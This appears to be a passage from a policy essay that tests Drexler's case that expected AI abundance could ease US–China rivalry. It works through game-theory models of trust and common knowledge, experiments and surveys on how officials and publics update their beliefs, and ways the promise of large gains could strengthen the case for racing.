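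Taken literally, these numbers undercut his argument. If an open contest is equally likely to bring +100 or −100, it is worth 0 on average. Against a rival who cooperates, seeking dominance yields 100 and cooperating yields 95. Against a rival who seeks dominance, doing the same yields 0 and cooperating yields −100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by seeking dominance whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Two leaders who understood the matrix perfectly would still compete, and each would get 0 instead of 95.

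Drexler's claim needs a further assumption, and his own argument that nobody can be sure of winning supplies it. The payoff of 100 assumes that a bid for dominance against a cooperating rival always succeeds. If it fails with probability *f*, and failure costs −100, the bid is worth

100(1 − *f*) − 100*f* = 100 − 200*f*,

which is less than 95 as soon as *f* exceeds 0.025. One failure in forty is enough to make cooperation the better reply to a cooperator. That is a low bar, and a bid to dominate a nuclear power would very probably clear it.

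Each side still does better to compete if the other competes. The situation has become what game theorists call a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together but must settle for smaller game if they doubt each other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the dangers of a race to superintelligence create the same structure, which they call a trust dilemma. Both sides would prefer mutual restraint, and each will race only if it expects the other to.

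### How sure each side has to be

Let *q* be the probability that a side gives to its rival cooperating, and suppose that a bid for dominance against a cooperator fails 10% of the time, so that it is worth 80. The side's two options are then worth

cooperating: 95*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 195*q* − 100

seeking dominance: 80*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 80*q*.

Cooperating is better when 195*q* − 100 is greater than 80*q*, that is, when 115*q* is greater than 100. The side must be at least 87% sure that its rival will cooperate.

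A government might value mutual competition below 0, either because it dreads the gamble or because it expects to lose more often than it wins. At −50, which corresponds to losing three times in four, seeking dominance is worth 80*q* − 50(1 − *q*) = 130*q* − 50. Cooperating is then better when 65*q* exceeds 50, so the required confidence falls to 77%. Other failure rates give the following figures.

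| Chance that a bid against a cooperator fails | Value of the bid | Confidence needed if mutual competition is worth 0 | Confidence needed if it is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 90 | 95% | 91% |
| 10% | 80 | 87% | 77% |
| 25% | 50 | 69% | 53% |
| 50% | 0 | 51% | 34% |

In these figures, a trusting side gets −100 even when the rival's bid fails. If the trusting side got +100 in those cases, the 87% would fall only slightly, to 84%.

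Katzke and Futerman write that the critical probability falls as the gap in value between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens. This is true when the gap widens because a race has become more dangerous, but hardly true when it widens because there is more to share. If greater abundance added 50 points to the value of cooperating and to the value of winning, whether in an open contest or against a cooperator, then with a 10% failure rate the gap would widen from 95 to 120. But the critical probability would fall only from 87% to 86%, because the same abundance would also make dominance more attractive. Past a certain point, then, telling leaders about still larger gains does very little to reduce the trust they need.

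### What common knowledge adds

A rival's choice depends on how confident it is that the other side will cooperate. If each side needs to be 87% sure of this, Washington must be 87% sure that Beijing is 87% sure that Washington will cooperate, and so on. Doubt at any level can lead a side to compete. Drexler says that most people regard defensive stability as technically implausible, so competition is the only option they take seriously. A government that still thinks this will compete, and a government that has been convinced otherwise may also compete if it suspects that its rival still thinks this.

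The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains that nobody can think through an endless chain of "she knows that I know", so Lewis derived the chain from a few conditions on a public event. Everyone has reason to believe that the event happened, and the event gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe this. The event also indicates the same conclusion to everyone, and they know that they share the standards of reasoning that lead to it. The rest of the chain follows by implication, whether or not anyone thinks it through. Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because nothing guarantees that what people commonly "know" is true. The same concern applies to abundance, which is a forecast and could turn out to be wrong even if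 everyone shares it.

The mathematician Robert Aumann gave a different test in 1976, based on what each party can and cannot tell apart. Imagine three possible situations:

1. Both governments expect abundance, and Beijing has learned that Washington does.
2. Both governments expect abundance, but Beijing can't tell whether Washington does.
3. Beijing expects abundance and Washington doesn't, but Beijing can't tell.

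Washington knows Beijing's view but can't distinguish situation 1 from situation 2, and Beijing can't distinguish situation 2 from situation 3. If situation 1 is the real one, both governments know that both expect abundance, so they have mutual knowledge. But Washington can't rule out situation 2, where Beijing couldn't rule out situation 3. By Aumann's test, a fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation that such a chain can reach. Their shared expectation of abundance isn't common knowledge, because Washington doesn't expect abundance in situation 3.

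The failure affects what the governments do. Washington competes in situation 3, so Beijing competes in situation 2 if it thinks situation 3 is more than 13% likely. Washington in turn competes in situation 1 if it thinks situation 2 is more than 13% likely, even though both governments want to cooperate and each knows that the other does.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that private assurances, however many, need not amount to common knowledge. In the game, only one of two players learns which situation they are in, and their computers then exchange automatic confirmations, any of which may get lost. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) retells it with two generals on opposite hills. Each gains 1 if both attack an unprepared enemy, and gets 0 by staying put. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a prepared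 enemy, loses *M*, which is greater than 1. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is prepared. If it isn't, he sends a messenger, the second general sends back a confirmation, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a messenger gets lost.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the enemy is prepared, and that each messenger has a 1% chance of getting lost. The reasoning then goes as follows:

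1. The second general has heard nothing. Either the enemy is prepared (10%) or it is unprepared and the first messenger got lost (0.9%). He is about 92% sure that the enemy is prepared, so he stays put.
2. The first general has sent a message and received no reply. Either his messenger got lost (1%) or the messenger arrived and the reply got lost (0.99%). It is slightly more likely than not that the second general heard nothing and will stay put, so the first general does too.
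3. The second general has sent a confirmation and heard nothing back. By the same reasoning, it is slightly more likely than not that his confirmation never arrived. The first general would then stay put, so the second does as well.

The same step repeats after ten messages or a thousand. However many get through, neither general attacks.

Drexler's matrix with a 10% failure rate has the same structure. A side that cooperates scores 15 points more than it would by seeking dominance if its rival also cooperates, and 100 points less if its rival doesn't, which is equivalent to an *M* of about 6.7. Cooperation could in principle fail in the same way between two powers that relied on back channels and waited for a reply to every reply.

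Real diplomats would probably go ahead after enough messages. Rubinstein remarked that his result is counterintuitive, since most people would expect a player who had exchanged seventeen messages to go ahead. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has argued that the paradox depends on assuming common knowledge that both players are rational. If one of them thinks it likely enough that the other will go ahead regardless, a few messages are enough. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson found that the long exchanges don't occur if sending messages or attending to them takes effort or money. The game predicts behaviour poorly, but it shows that each further private assurance can add less security than it appears to.

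### A workable substitute

In the same year as Rubinstein's paper, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet described a different way to approximate common knowledge. They allowed belief weaker than certainty but required it at every level, whereas Rubinstein's players have certainty that stops after a finite number of levels. With a threshold of 90%, for example, each party must be at least 90% sure of the fact, at least 90% sure that the other is that sure, and so on without end. This is called common *p*-belief, where *p* is the threshold.

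Morris and Shin report that if both players would strictly prefer to keep to an arrangement under common knowledge, they will also keep to it under common *p*-belief for some *p* below 1. For the generals, that *p* is *M*/(*M* + 1). When *M* is 6.7, *p* is 87%, the figure from Drexler's matrix.

The generals can reach common belief by communicating less. Suppose the first general sends one message and the second sends no confirmation. If the message arrives, the second general is certain that the enemy is unprepared, and the first is 99% sure that the second knows. The enemy's unpreparedness is then common 99%-belief, and both can attack. With Drexler's payoffs, a single message would be enough if it got through more than 87% of the time. The confirmations prevented the attack because each general came to treat the latest one as necessary and then had to doubt that it had arrived.

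When the required confidence is below one half, communication matters much less. Morris and Shin give a result for two parties who start from the same prior probabilities. If a fact has a prior probability of 1 − *d*, then for any *p* below one half it is common *p*-belief with a probability of at least

1 − *d*(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*),

however badly the parties communicate. The lowest figure in the table of confidence levels is 34%. If both governments began by thinking it 90% likely that both accepted Drexler's picture, that would be common 34%-belief at least 79% of the time, with no summit or announcement. Rival governments may well not share priors, so this is a best case. Still, it suggests that persuading leaders that a bid for dominance is a coin toss, and an open contest worse than one, would do more to ease the problem of trust than persuading them that the gains are enormous.

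Common *p*-belief has a limit that affects what the two sides could agree to. Morris and Shin imagine the generals in peacetime, trying to meet on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but one of them has only a forecast. Unless the forecast is perfect, the only convention that both have reason to follow is to ignore the weather and meet at a fixed spot. Because they can choose any point along the street, even small differences in information undermine a convention that depends on the weather. An agreement that each side will slow AI by as much as it thinks the danger warrants might fail in the same way, and a fixed limit would be safer.

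### Joint statements, shared assessments and summits

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote a book about common knowledge called *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025), says in *From Game Theory to Gossip* that people grasp common knowledge as a single impression that something is public. The child who calls the emperor naked tells the crowd nothing new, but now everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. Public protest works the same way, which helps explain why Russian police arrested a woman in 2022 for holding up a blank sign. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Pinker credited the point about demonstrations to Michael Chwe, whose *Rational Ritual* argues that public ceremonies matter partly because each person present can see that the others are watching too.

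A summit is a ceremony of this kind. If two leaders announce together that AI could make both countries far richer, neither can later suppose that the other never heard it. But only the words become common knowledge, and diplomats often choose words that each government can read in its own way. Pinker observes that people use veiled language to keep a shared understanding from becoming undeniable. A communiqué praising "the benefits of AI for all" would meet most of Lewis's conditions, but not the one that requires both sides to draw the same conclusion.

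A shared assessment would better meet that condition, because a panel of experts from both countries could publish its reasoning along with its estimates. Aumann proved that two people with the same priors can't disagree if their estimates are common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later showed that such people will reach agreement by exchanging estimates back and forth. But economists and AI researchers know each other's growth forecasts and remain as far apart as 4% and 100% a year, so they evidently don't have the same priors. A joint report with a range that wide would make the doubt common knowledge, and each government would then know that its rival had good reason not to believe in abundance.

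Timing also matters. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, every message arrives, either immediately or after a short delay, but the generals have no synchronised clocks. Each waits to avoid attacking first, so neither ever attacks. A joint statement can prevent this by naming a date. Pinker gives the example of Sweden's switch to driving on the right, which the authorities announced long in advance and carried out everywhere at the same moment.

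With more than two powers, a series of bilateral meetings may not be enough to create common knowledge among them all. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the coordination failure in the electronic mail game can persist among several players who meet publicly but never all together. The US–China dialogue agreed in September 2026 could make something common knowledge between those two governments, but any other state that mattered to the race would have to take part for it to share that common knowledge.

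Even if both sides had full common knowledge of the payoffs, there would still be two stable outcomes, because competing is the best reply to a competitor. The sides need something to direct them to the better outcome. Thomas Schelling called this a focal point, an option that each party expects the other to think of. According to a summary by SuperSummary, Pinker's book treats the norm against changing borders by force and the taboo on nuclear weapons as focal points between states. A statement of what each power intends to do would work better as a focal point than a statement of what AI could produce.

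Publicity also has a drawback. Pinker told Mounk that dominance rests on common knowledge too, so a party that backs down in public can expect others to press it again. A leader might privately accept that the rival should prosper but refuse to say so publicly.

### Quiet spread through analysts

Drexler mostly relies on the idea passing quietly from analyst to analyst until it is familiar inside rival governments. This can leave each government unsure what the others know, and in Chwe's model of revolt, that kind of uncertainty can prevent people from acting together. Four people will each revolt only if at least three of them do, and each knows the willingness only of those she talks to. If they stand in a square and each talks to her two neighbours, each knows of three willing people, counting herself. But she doesn't know whether her neighbours know of enough others, so she stays at home,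 and so does everyone else. If three of them all talk to one another instead, those three have common knowledge of their willingness, and they revolt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from Chwe's work that links between acquaintances spread information quickly across a society, but that common knowledge arises faster among close friends, whose friends tend to know one another. Drexler asks each reader to pass the argument on to more than one other person, which suits links between acquaintances. This might convince a thousand analysts in each capital yet leave all of them unsure whether their counterparts in the other capital are convinced too.

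Track-two dialogue is closer to the triangle. Experts who meet for years can learn exactly what the others think. But their common knowledge doesn't extend to the leaders, who each hear a private report and have to guess what the rival's experts said at home and whether anyone listened. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler writes that a power pressing for cooperation can safely assume that some analysts and decision-makers on the other side agree with it. That seems likely, but a side that needs to be 87% sure of its rival's conduct can't rely on sympathetic analysts alone.

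Spreading the idea of abundance quietly is useful preparation for a public statement. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", the child's remark worked because everyone had already seen that the emperor was naked. A joint statement about abundance would sound like a pleasantry if the governments had never considered the idea, but after years of expert talks it might confirm something both sides already half believed.

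### A rival that only pretends

All of this assumes that each side means what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* state that an announcement produces common knowledge only if the speaker is telling the truth. Pinker told Mounk that talk is worthless in a prisoner's dilemma but reinforces itself in a stag hunt, where a hunter who says he will bring his bow has no reason not to bring it.

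In Rousseau's stag hunt, a hunter who means to catch rabbits gains nothing by persuading his partner to hunt stag, but in Drexler's game, a power that means to seek dominance gains a great deal if its rival holds back: 80 points against 0, at a 10% failure rate. It will therefore profess a belief in shared abundance as readily as a sincere power would. Suppose Washington starts out thinking Beijing is equally likely to cooperate or compete, and that a cooperative Beijing would certainly profess this belief. If a competitive Beijing would profess it with probability *r*, then hearing it raises Washington's confidence that Beijing will cooperate to 1/(1 + *r*). For that confidence to reach 87%, *r* must be no more than 0.15. Since a competitive Beijing would lose little by professing the belief, *r* is probably close to 1, and Washington learns almost nothing.

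Drexler argues that if a state understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it, the refusal points to hostile intent, and the other side can prepare for the worst. But a government that refuses because it doubts the forecasts looks the same from outside as one that refuses because it wants to win. And if refusal brings suspicion, hostile governments have one more reason to profess agreement, which makes such professions even less credible. His use of Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings is more helpful. The hearer of a threat has to decide whether to believe the speaker's promise to punish, whereas a warning that an uncontrolled race could destroy both countries describes a situation the hearer can check without trusting the speaker.

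Katzke and Futerman look to verification for assurance about conduct. They regard a public promise as a weak commitment, because no loss of reputation can outweigh a state's survival. Verification doesn't change the payoffs, but it lets each side see what the other is doing, and it doesn't have to be perfect. In the example above, if inspections caught 85% of cheats and never accused an honest party, a clean result would raise Washington's confidence from 50% to 87%.

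The main obstacle to arms control, according to Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is that inspections thorough enough to prove a state's compliance may also reveal enough to endanger it. Katzke and Futerman accept that this probably rules out controls on AI in general, because its military and civilian uses look so alike. They think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to identify because it would need enormous data centres, though they note that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could change that.

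Verification reduces each power's need to know whether the other believes in abundance, if each can watch the other's data centres. Belief still affects how long the restraint will last. Inspectors can establish that a rival is keeping to a limit this year, but not that it would keep to it if a decisive lead came within reach.

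## Evidence on whether officials and publics change their beliefs when informed

Drexler's plan depends on officials coming to expect abundance once someone has explained it to them. In experiments, officials shown new evidence have, on average, moved their beliefs towards it. But those experiments dealt with matters such as early schooling and tax collection, where national survival was not at stake. Nearly all the evidence on AI and the rivalry with China comes from surveys of the public, and very few of those surveys tested a message about gains.

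### Mayors who learned about research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. In the first, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own town. Each started with 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn the result of one randomly chosen trial. They offered 45 tickets on average, which the researchers roughly valued at $36. Those who saw a result then guessed again.

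In their second guesses, the officials on average gave about one-third of the weight to the trial and two-thirds to their earlier beliefs. They gave more weight to large trials than to small ones, and showed no sign of resisting results that contradicted their beliefs. But individual responses varied widely. About 28% did not move at all, 15% moved away from the result, 13% overshot it, and only 43% moved part of the way towards it. Officials could answer only in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, so rounding may explain some of the odd cases.

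The second experiment followed mayors for longer. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session about research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of them attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the probability that a municipality sent such reminders by 10 percentage points. In the control group, 32% of municipalities sent them. Being invited raised adoption by only about 4 points on average, because most invited mayors did not attend. The session also had a lasting effect on what mayors and their municipalities' tax staff believed about the letters.

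Few experiments have followed information from a briefing to a government's decision, and this one is encouraging for efforts to change policy by informing leaders. But Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, simple and politically harmless. A mayor can adopt them without much help, and they bring in revenue whatever other towns do, whereas a president who slows an AI programme needs the consent of many other people and takes a risk that depends on what the rival does. The researchers also acknowledge that some mayors may have acted because the session drew their attention to tax compliance, rather than because the evidence persuaded them.

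### Officials facing uncertain evidence

Mayors make the final decisions in their towns, whereas Drexler wants to reach the analysts who brief decision-makers. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people closer to that description, at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning programme officers and mid-level government staff, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, and did so again after seeing new results.

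The policymakers began with higher expectations than the researchers and held them more confidently, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Across the sample, people gave more weight to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to the uncertainty of a result. In Vivalt and Coville's simulation, someone with these biases who read six studies would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader would expect 4.1. The range of effects the biased reader considered plausible would also be 31% narrower than it should be.

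A tendency to favour good news may not help Drexler spread the idea of abundance. In the experiment, good news meant that an aid programme worked better than expected, which everyone present could welcome. A security official who reads that AI could multiply output a thousandfold in both China and the United States may not see this as good news.

Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 of the respondents to divide a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Respondents gave cash transfers an extra 7.1% of the fund when the results for them were one percentage point better. When those results had wide margins of error, respondents gave cash transfers 8.4% less of the fund and further research 5.7% more of it. Growth forecasts for AI vary widely, so officials who behaved the same way would probably commission another study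 before changing policy.

### How far a forecast might move an official

The mayors' results allow an estimate of how partial persuasion would change the incentive to seek dominance. Suppose an official expects AI to increase total resources by 50% over ten years, then reads a forecast of thousandfold growth. She settles on a figure between the two on the logarithmic scale that Drexler uses. The table applies the earlier calculation, in which a failed attempt to take nine-tenths leaves the attempter where it started.

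| Weight given to the forecast | Total she now expects | Chance of failure at which the grab breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 59% |
| 5% | 2.1 | 45% |
| 15% | 4.0 | 30% |
| One-third | 13 | 19% |
| Full | 1,000 | 8% |

If officials gave Drexler's forecast as much weight as the mayors gave to a trial, the break-even chance would fall from 59% to 19%, most of the way to the figure for someone fully convinced. Drexler therefore doesn't need officials to believe his whole forecast.

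He may not get a weight of one-third, however. In the standard model of rational learning, which Hjort and colleagues use as a benchmark, the weight on new evidence is

prior variance / (prior variance + variance of the evidence).

Officials who are unsure of their own view and trust the evidence change their beliefs a lot. The mayors were reading trials of real programmes, and the results were in broadly the same range as their own guesses. No trial supports a forecast of thousandfold growth, and many economists would tell an official that it is wrong. An official seems more likely to give the forecast a weight of 5% or less at first. At 5%, a grab still looks attractive to anyone who puts its chance of success above about 55%.

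Decisions of this size also involve groups. If each of five officials independently had a 28% chance of not changing their beliefs at all, all five would change them only about one time in five.

Correcting a belief does not always change an opinion, either. The political scientist Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially, but that correcting this error did little to change the politicians' opinions, according to the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024). An official could likewise accept a higher growth forecast and keep the same view of China.

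### Whether the public can stand in for officials

Since officials are hard to recruit, most studies of persuasion about foreign policy use ordinary citizens. Joshua Kertzer's 2022 review gives some support to this practice. He collected 162 comparisons from studies that ran the same experiment on political elites and on the public. After he corrected for the number of tests, the two groups responded differently in only 19 (12%). Their foreign-policy attitudes were also similar once he adjusted for demographic differences, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90.

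In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) confirmed Kertzer's results but found them hard to interpret because few treatments had any detectable effect. After they set aside placebos and other unsuitable cases, only 28 treatments significantly affected the public and only 30 significantly affected elites. If a message has no effect on either group, the two will appear to respond alike. Among the 30 treatments that affected elites, the public responded differently in 19. That proportion is probably too high, because effects exaggerated by chance are more likely to be significant. But a message that works on voters may well fail with officials, or the reverse.

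Surveys show some signs of such differences over AI. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters polled by YouGov agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found that respondents with high education, high income and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether to regulate AI nationally or internationally.

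### Where zero-sum thinking comes from

Drexler wants to replace zero-sum beliefs, so it matters how deeply people hold them. For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,400 US residents about their politics and about four generations of their families. People who thought that one group's gain tends to be another's loss were more likely to support government redistribution and affirmative action, which the left usually favors, and restrictive immigration policies, which the right usually favors.

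Chinoy and colleagues trace zero-sum thinking to people's own experiences and those of their ancestors. It varied with how much upward mobility a family had seen, whether people had immigrated or lived among immigrants, and whether their ancestors had been enslaved. If zero-sum beliefs come from such experiences, a briefing paper is unlikely to remove them. A leader might accept that AI will make the world much richer and still feel that China's share comes out of America's.

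The study did not try to change anyone's beliefs, though, and it measured a general outlook on society. An official could think about immigration in zero-sum terms and still see that a particular treaty benefits both sides. The study also did not directly examine how Americans view China. The American Economic Association's summary, *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), makes that connection by citing Trump's rhetoric, which pitted China against the United States much as it pitted immigrants against native-born citizens. According to the summary, this rhetoric may have appealed to zero-sum thinkers of all parties. If so, politicians who want to race already have an audience for their message.

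### Messages about an AI race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe compared messages about an AI race directly, in a survey that they published in 2019, several years before most people had used a chatbot. As they describe in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all respondents read that an AI arms race was beginning, and some then read one of three short news articles:

- The nationalist article urged the United States to invest heavily in order to stay ahead of China.
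- The risk article warned that an arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One favoured more investment in military AI even if it risked worsening the arms race, and the other favoured cooperation with China even if the US lost some advantages. Only the risk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but Zhang and Dafoe report no matching rise in support for cooperation. The survey had 2,000 respondents in total (*Appendix C*), and only a fraction of them read each article.

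Both articles warned of war and neither described what cooperation would bring, so the experiment can't establish that fear works and appeals to common humanity don't, although people sometimes interpret it that way. The articles also differed in the person quoted and in what he said, so respondents may simply have reacted to Musk and Hawking differently.

Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many people agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work with China. A campaign could therefore raise support for cooperation without lowering support for the race, and researchers who measured only support for cooperation would count it as a success.

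Later experiments have mostly compared different kinds of danger. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain across three studies. Some saw headlines about catastrophic risk, some about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and some about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Reading five headlines about catastrophic risk slightly raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

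The headlines about benefits are the closest to Drexler's message, but Hoes and Gilardi's published analysis focuses on whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. None of the outcomes they measured concerned rivalry between states.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test on 1,063 people of which messages would mobilise the public. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Zhang and Dafoe measured a different outcome, which may explain why a warning of catastrophe was the only message that worked in their study. A threat can make someone less keen on weapons without making her join a campaign. It is more worrying for Drexler that people responded best to messages about things close to their own lives, because abundance on the scale of the solar system is remote from them.

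Appeals to rivalry can also move opinion. The pollster America's New Majority Project asked Americans about AI policy before and after they considered the possibility of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. The same people answered both times and there was no control group, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed the question's purpose.

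Some tests have been too small to be very informative. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from a LessWrong channel estimated the chances of four kinds of US–China cooperation. About half of the participants first imagined being president during an AI crisis. With about 21 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large effects, of nearly a standard deviation.

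### What people already think about leading and cooperating

A campaign for abundance would have to overcome the importance many Americans place on US leadership in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, which did not test any message. In it, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and 37% gave it a ten. People who said they were more familiar with AI valued American leadership more, even after RAND controlled for age, sex and education. They were no more or less concerned about Chinese leadership than other respondents.

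RAND suggests that many Americans want to lead in AI because they see opportunities in the technology. If so, teaching people about AI's promise might make them keener to win. But this is only a correlation, and people who already cared about technological leadership may have taken more interest in AI. Having used ChatGPT is also not the same as understanding an argument about shared gains.

Most American voters also preferred stricter rules for AI in April 2026, even if this might give China the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Answers seem to depend heavily on whether a question presents leadership as good in itself or as something that requires trade-offs, so a politician could find a majority either for pursuing the lead or for stricter rules.

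Less is known about Chinese opinion, which is a serious gap because the strategy depends on both sides. Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 each in China and the United States, to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Overall, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, but chose international regulation over national regulation by only about 3 points. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, so support for an international approach was weakest in the two countries whose cooperation matters most. The survey asked about regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not about an agreement to end a race.

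Experts might be easier to persuade, but researchers know little about their views. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends surveying AI experts in both countries on the risks and the best ways to address them. It predicts contradictory answers at first, though perhaps with some unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries.

Officials' opinions of AI can change within a year. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for regulating AI rose by about 0.38 points on the survey's scale among Democrats, and the trend did not differ significantly between the parties. This fits Drexler's expectation that much of the persuasion will come from events, although the surveys cannot show what caused the change.

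### An experiment on abundance

Nobody appears to have tested the message of abundance on national-security officials, but such a test is feasible. Anton Peez of Goethe University Frankfurt has presented a paired experiment on the war in Ukraine whose participants included 253 US executive staffers.

Each participant would first answer three questions. How much larger will the world's total output be in ten years? How likely is China to keep an agreement to share the benefits of AI and hold back from seeking dominance? And how likely would an American bid for lasting dominance have to be to fail before the participant preferred an even split? The researchers would then assign each person at random to read one of four briefings of equal length:

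1. A neutral description of the AI industry.
2. The case for abundance.
3. The same case, with evidence that Chinese officials accept it.
4. A warning about the dangers of an uncontrolled race.

Participants would answer the questions again and then divide a fixed budget between extending the American lead, defending against attack, and developing ways to verify an agreement. The researchers would repeat both steps some months later, because Hjort and colleagues' first experiment measured beliefs only minutes after people read the evidence.

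The first question would show whether the briefing had changed anyone's expectations. Guntermann and Lenz found that most of the experiments they examined lacked this check. The third would test the arithmetic of sharing and grabbing. An official who moved from expecting 50% growth to expecting thousandfold growth should lower her answer steeply if she values resources logarithmically, but by less than half if she values them in proportion to their quantity. Comparing the second and third briefings would show whether learning about the other side's beliefs adds to trust. The budget would show whether any of these changes affected what officials recommend, although dividing an imaginary budget is very different from cancelling a real programme.

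Recruiting enough people would be the main difficulty. If the briefing had about the same effect as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, the experiment would need about 250 people in each of the four groups, or 1,000 officials, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking the questions both before and after the briefing would reduce that number, because it removes much of the variation between people. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 90 people per group would be enough, or 360 altogether.

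The third briefing also has to include accurate information about Chinese officials, so the researchers would have to question some of them first. Participants in track-two dialogues would be the easiest to reach. But they are probably among the people in either country most inclined to cooperate, and an American official would have good reason to ask whether they speak for anyone in power.

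## How the promise of great gains can strengthen the case for racing

The case for sharing AI's gains and the case for racing to seize them both assume that AI will be immensely productive. An official could therefore fully believe a briefing on abundance and become more eager to win the race. She might focus on the power AI would bring and pay little attention to the abundance. She might expect the winner to decide how to divide the gains. Or she might want an agreement but hold out for better terms, because they would matter for so long.

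### Hearing power instead of plenty

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued ways that true information can do harm. One is the attention hazard, in which the "mere drawing of attention" to a potent idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already public. People looking for a way to do harm have many options to search through, and discussion of the best ones makes their search easier. For example, defenders who focus on the threat of viral attacks show attackers that viruses are worth investigating.

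Talk of abundance draws attention to AI in much the same way. A thousandfold increase in productive capacity would include the capacity to build weapons, which a defence planner would notice first.

But Bostrom's mechanism depends on the listener still searching, and governments have already noticed AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump proclaiming in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Drexler's 2018 talk might have alerted a government to a prize it had overlooked. The same talk today would draw little extra attention to AI, though it could still change how large an official thinks the prize is. Keeping quiet would not help much either. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the idea is valuable.

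### When leaders expect the winner to set the terms

Rendall and colleagues cite Drexler for the hope that AI might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. They also note that some writers expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to take over the world, and that this possibility could itself start an arms race. A leader who holds both beliefs has a reason to race that is missing from the earlier arithmetic.

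In that arithmetic, a failed attempt to take nine-tenths put A back where it started, so failure cost A all of the growth. Suppose instead that the growth comes whatever happens, and that the race only settles which side gets nine-tenths and which gets one-tenth. If A wins with probability *w*, racing is worth

ln *G* + *w* ln 1.8 + (1 − *w*) ln 0.2,

while a safe even split is worth ln *G*. The growth term is the same on both sides and cancels out. A should race if its chance of winning is above about 73%, whether the total grows by half or a thousandfold.

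If A is sure that B will race anyway, the even split is no longer possible. A gets one-tenth for certain if it holds back and has some chance of nine-tenths if it races, so racing is better for A however small that chance is. On the logarithmic scale, winning is worth 2.2 more than losing at every level of growth. If A instead values resources in proportion to their quantity, thousandfold growth makes the difference between winning and losing a thousand times larger.

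The prospect of abundance gives leaders a reason not to race if they think a race could destroy the expected gains, but not if they think the race will only decide who owns them.

### Holding out for a better deal

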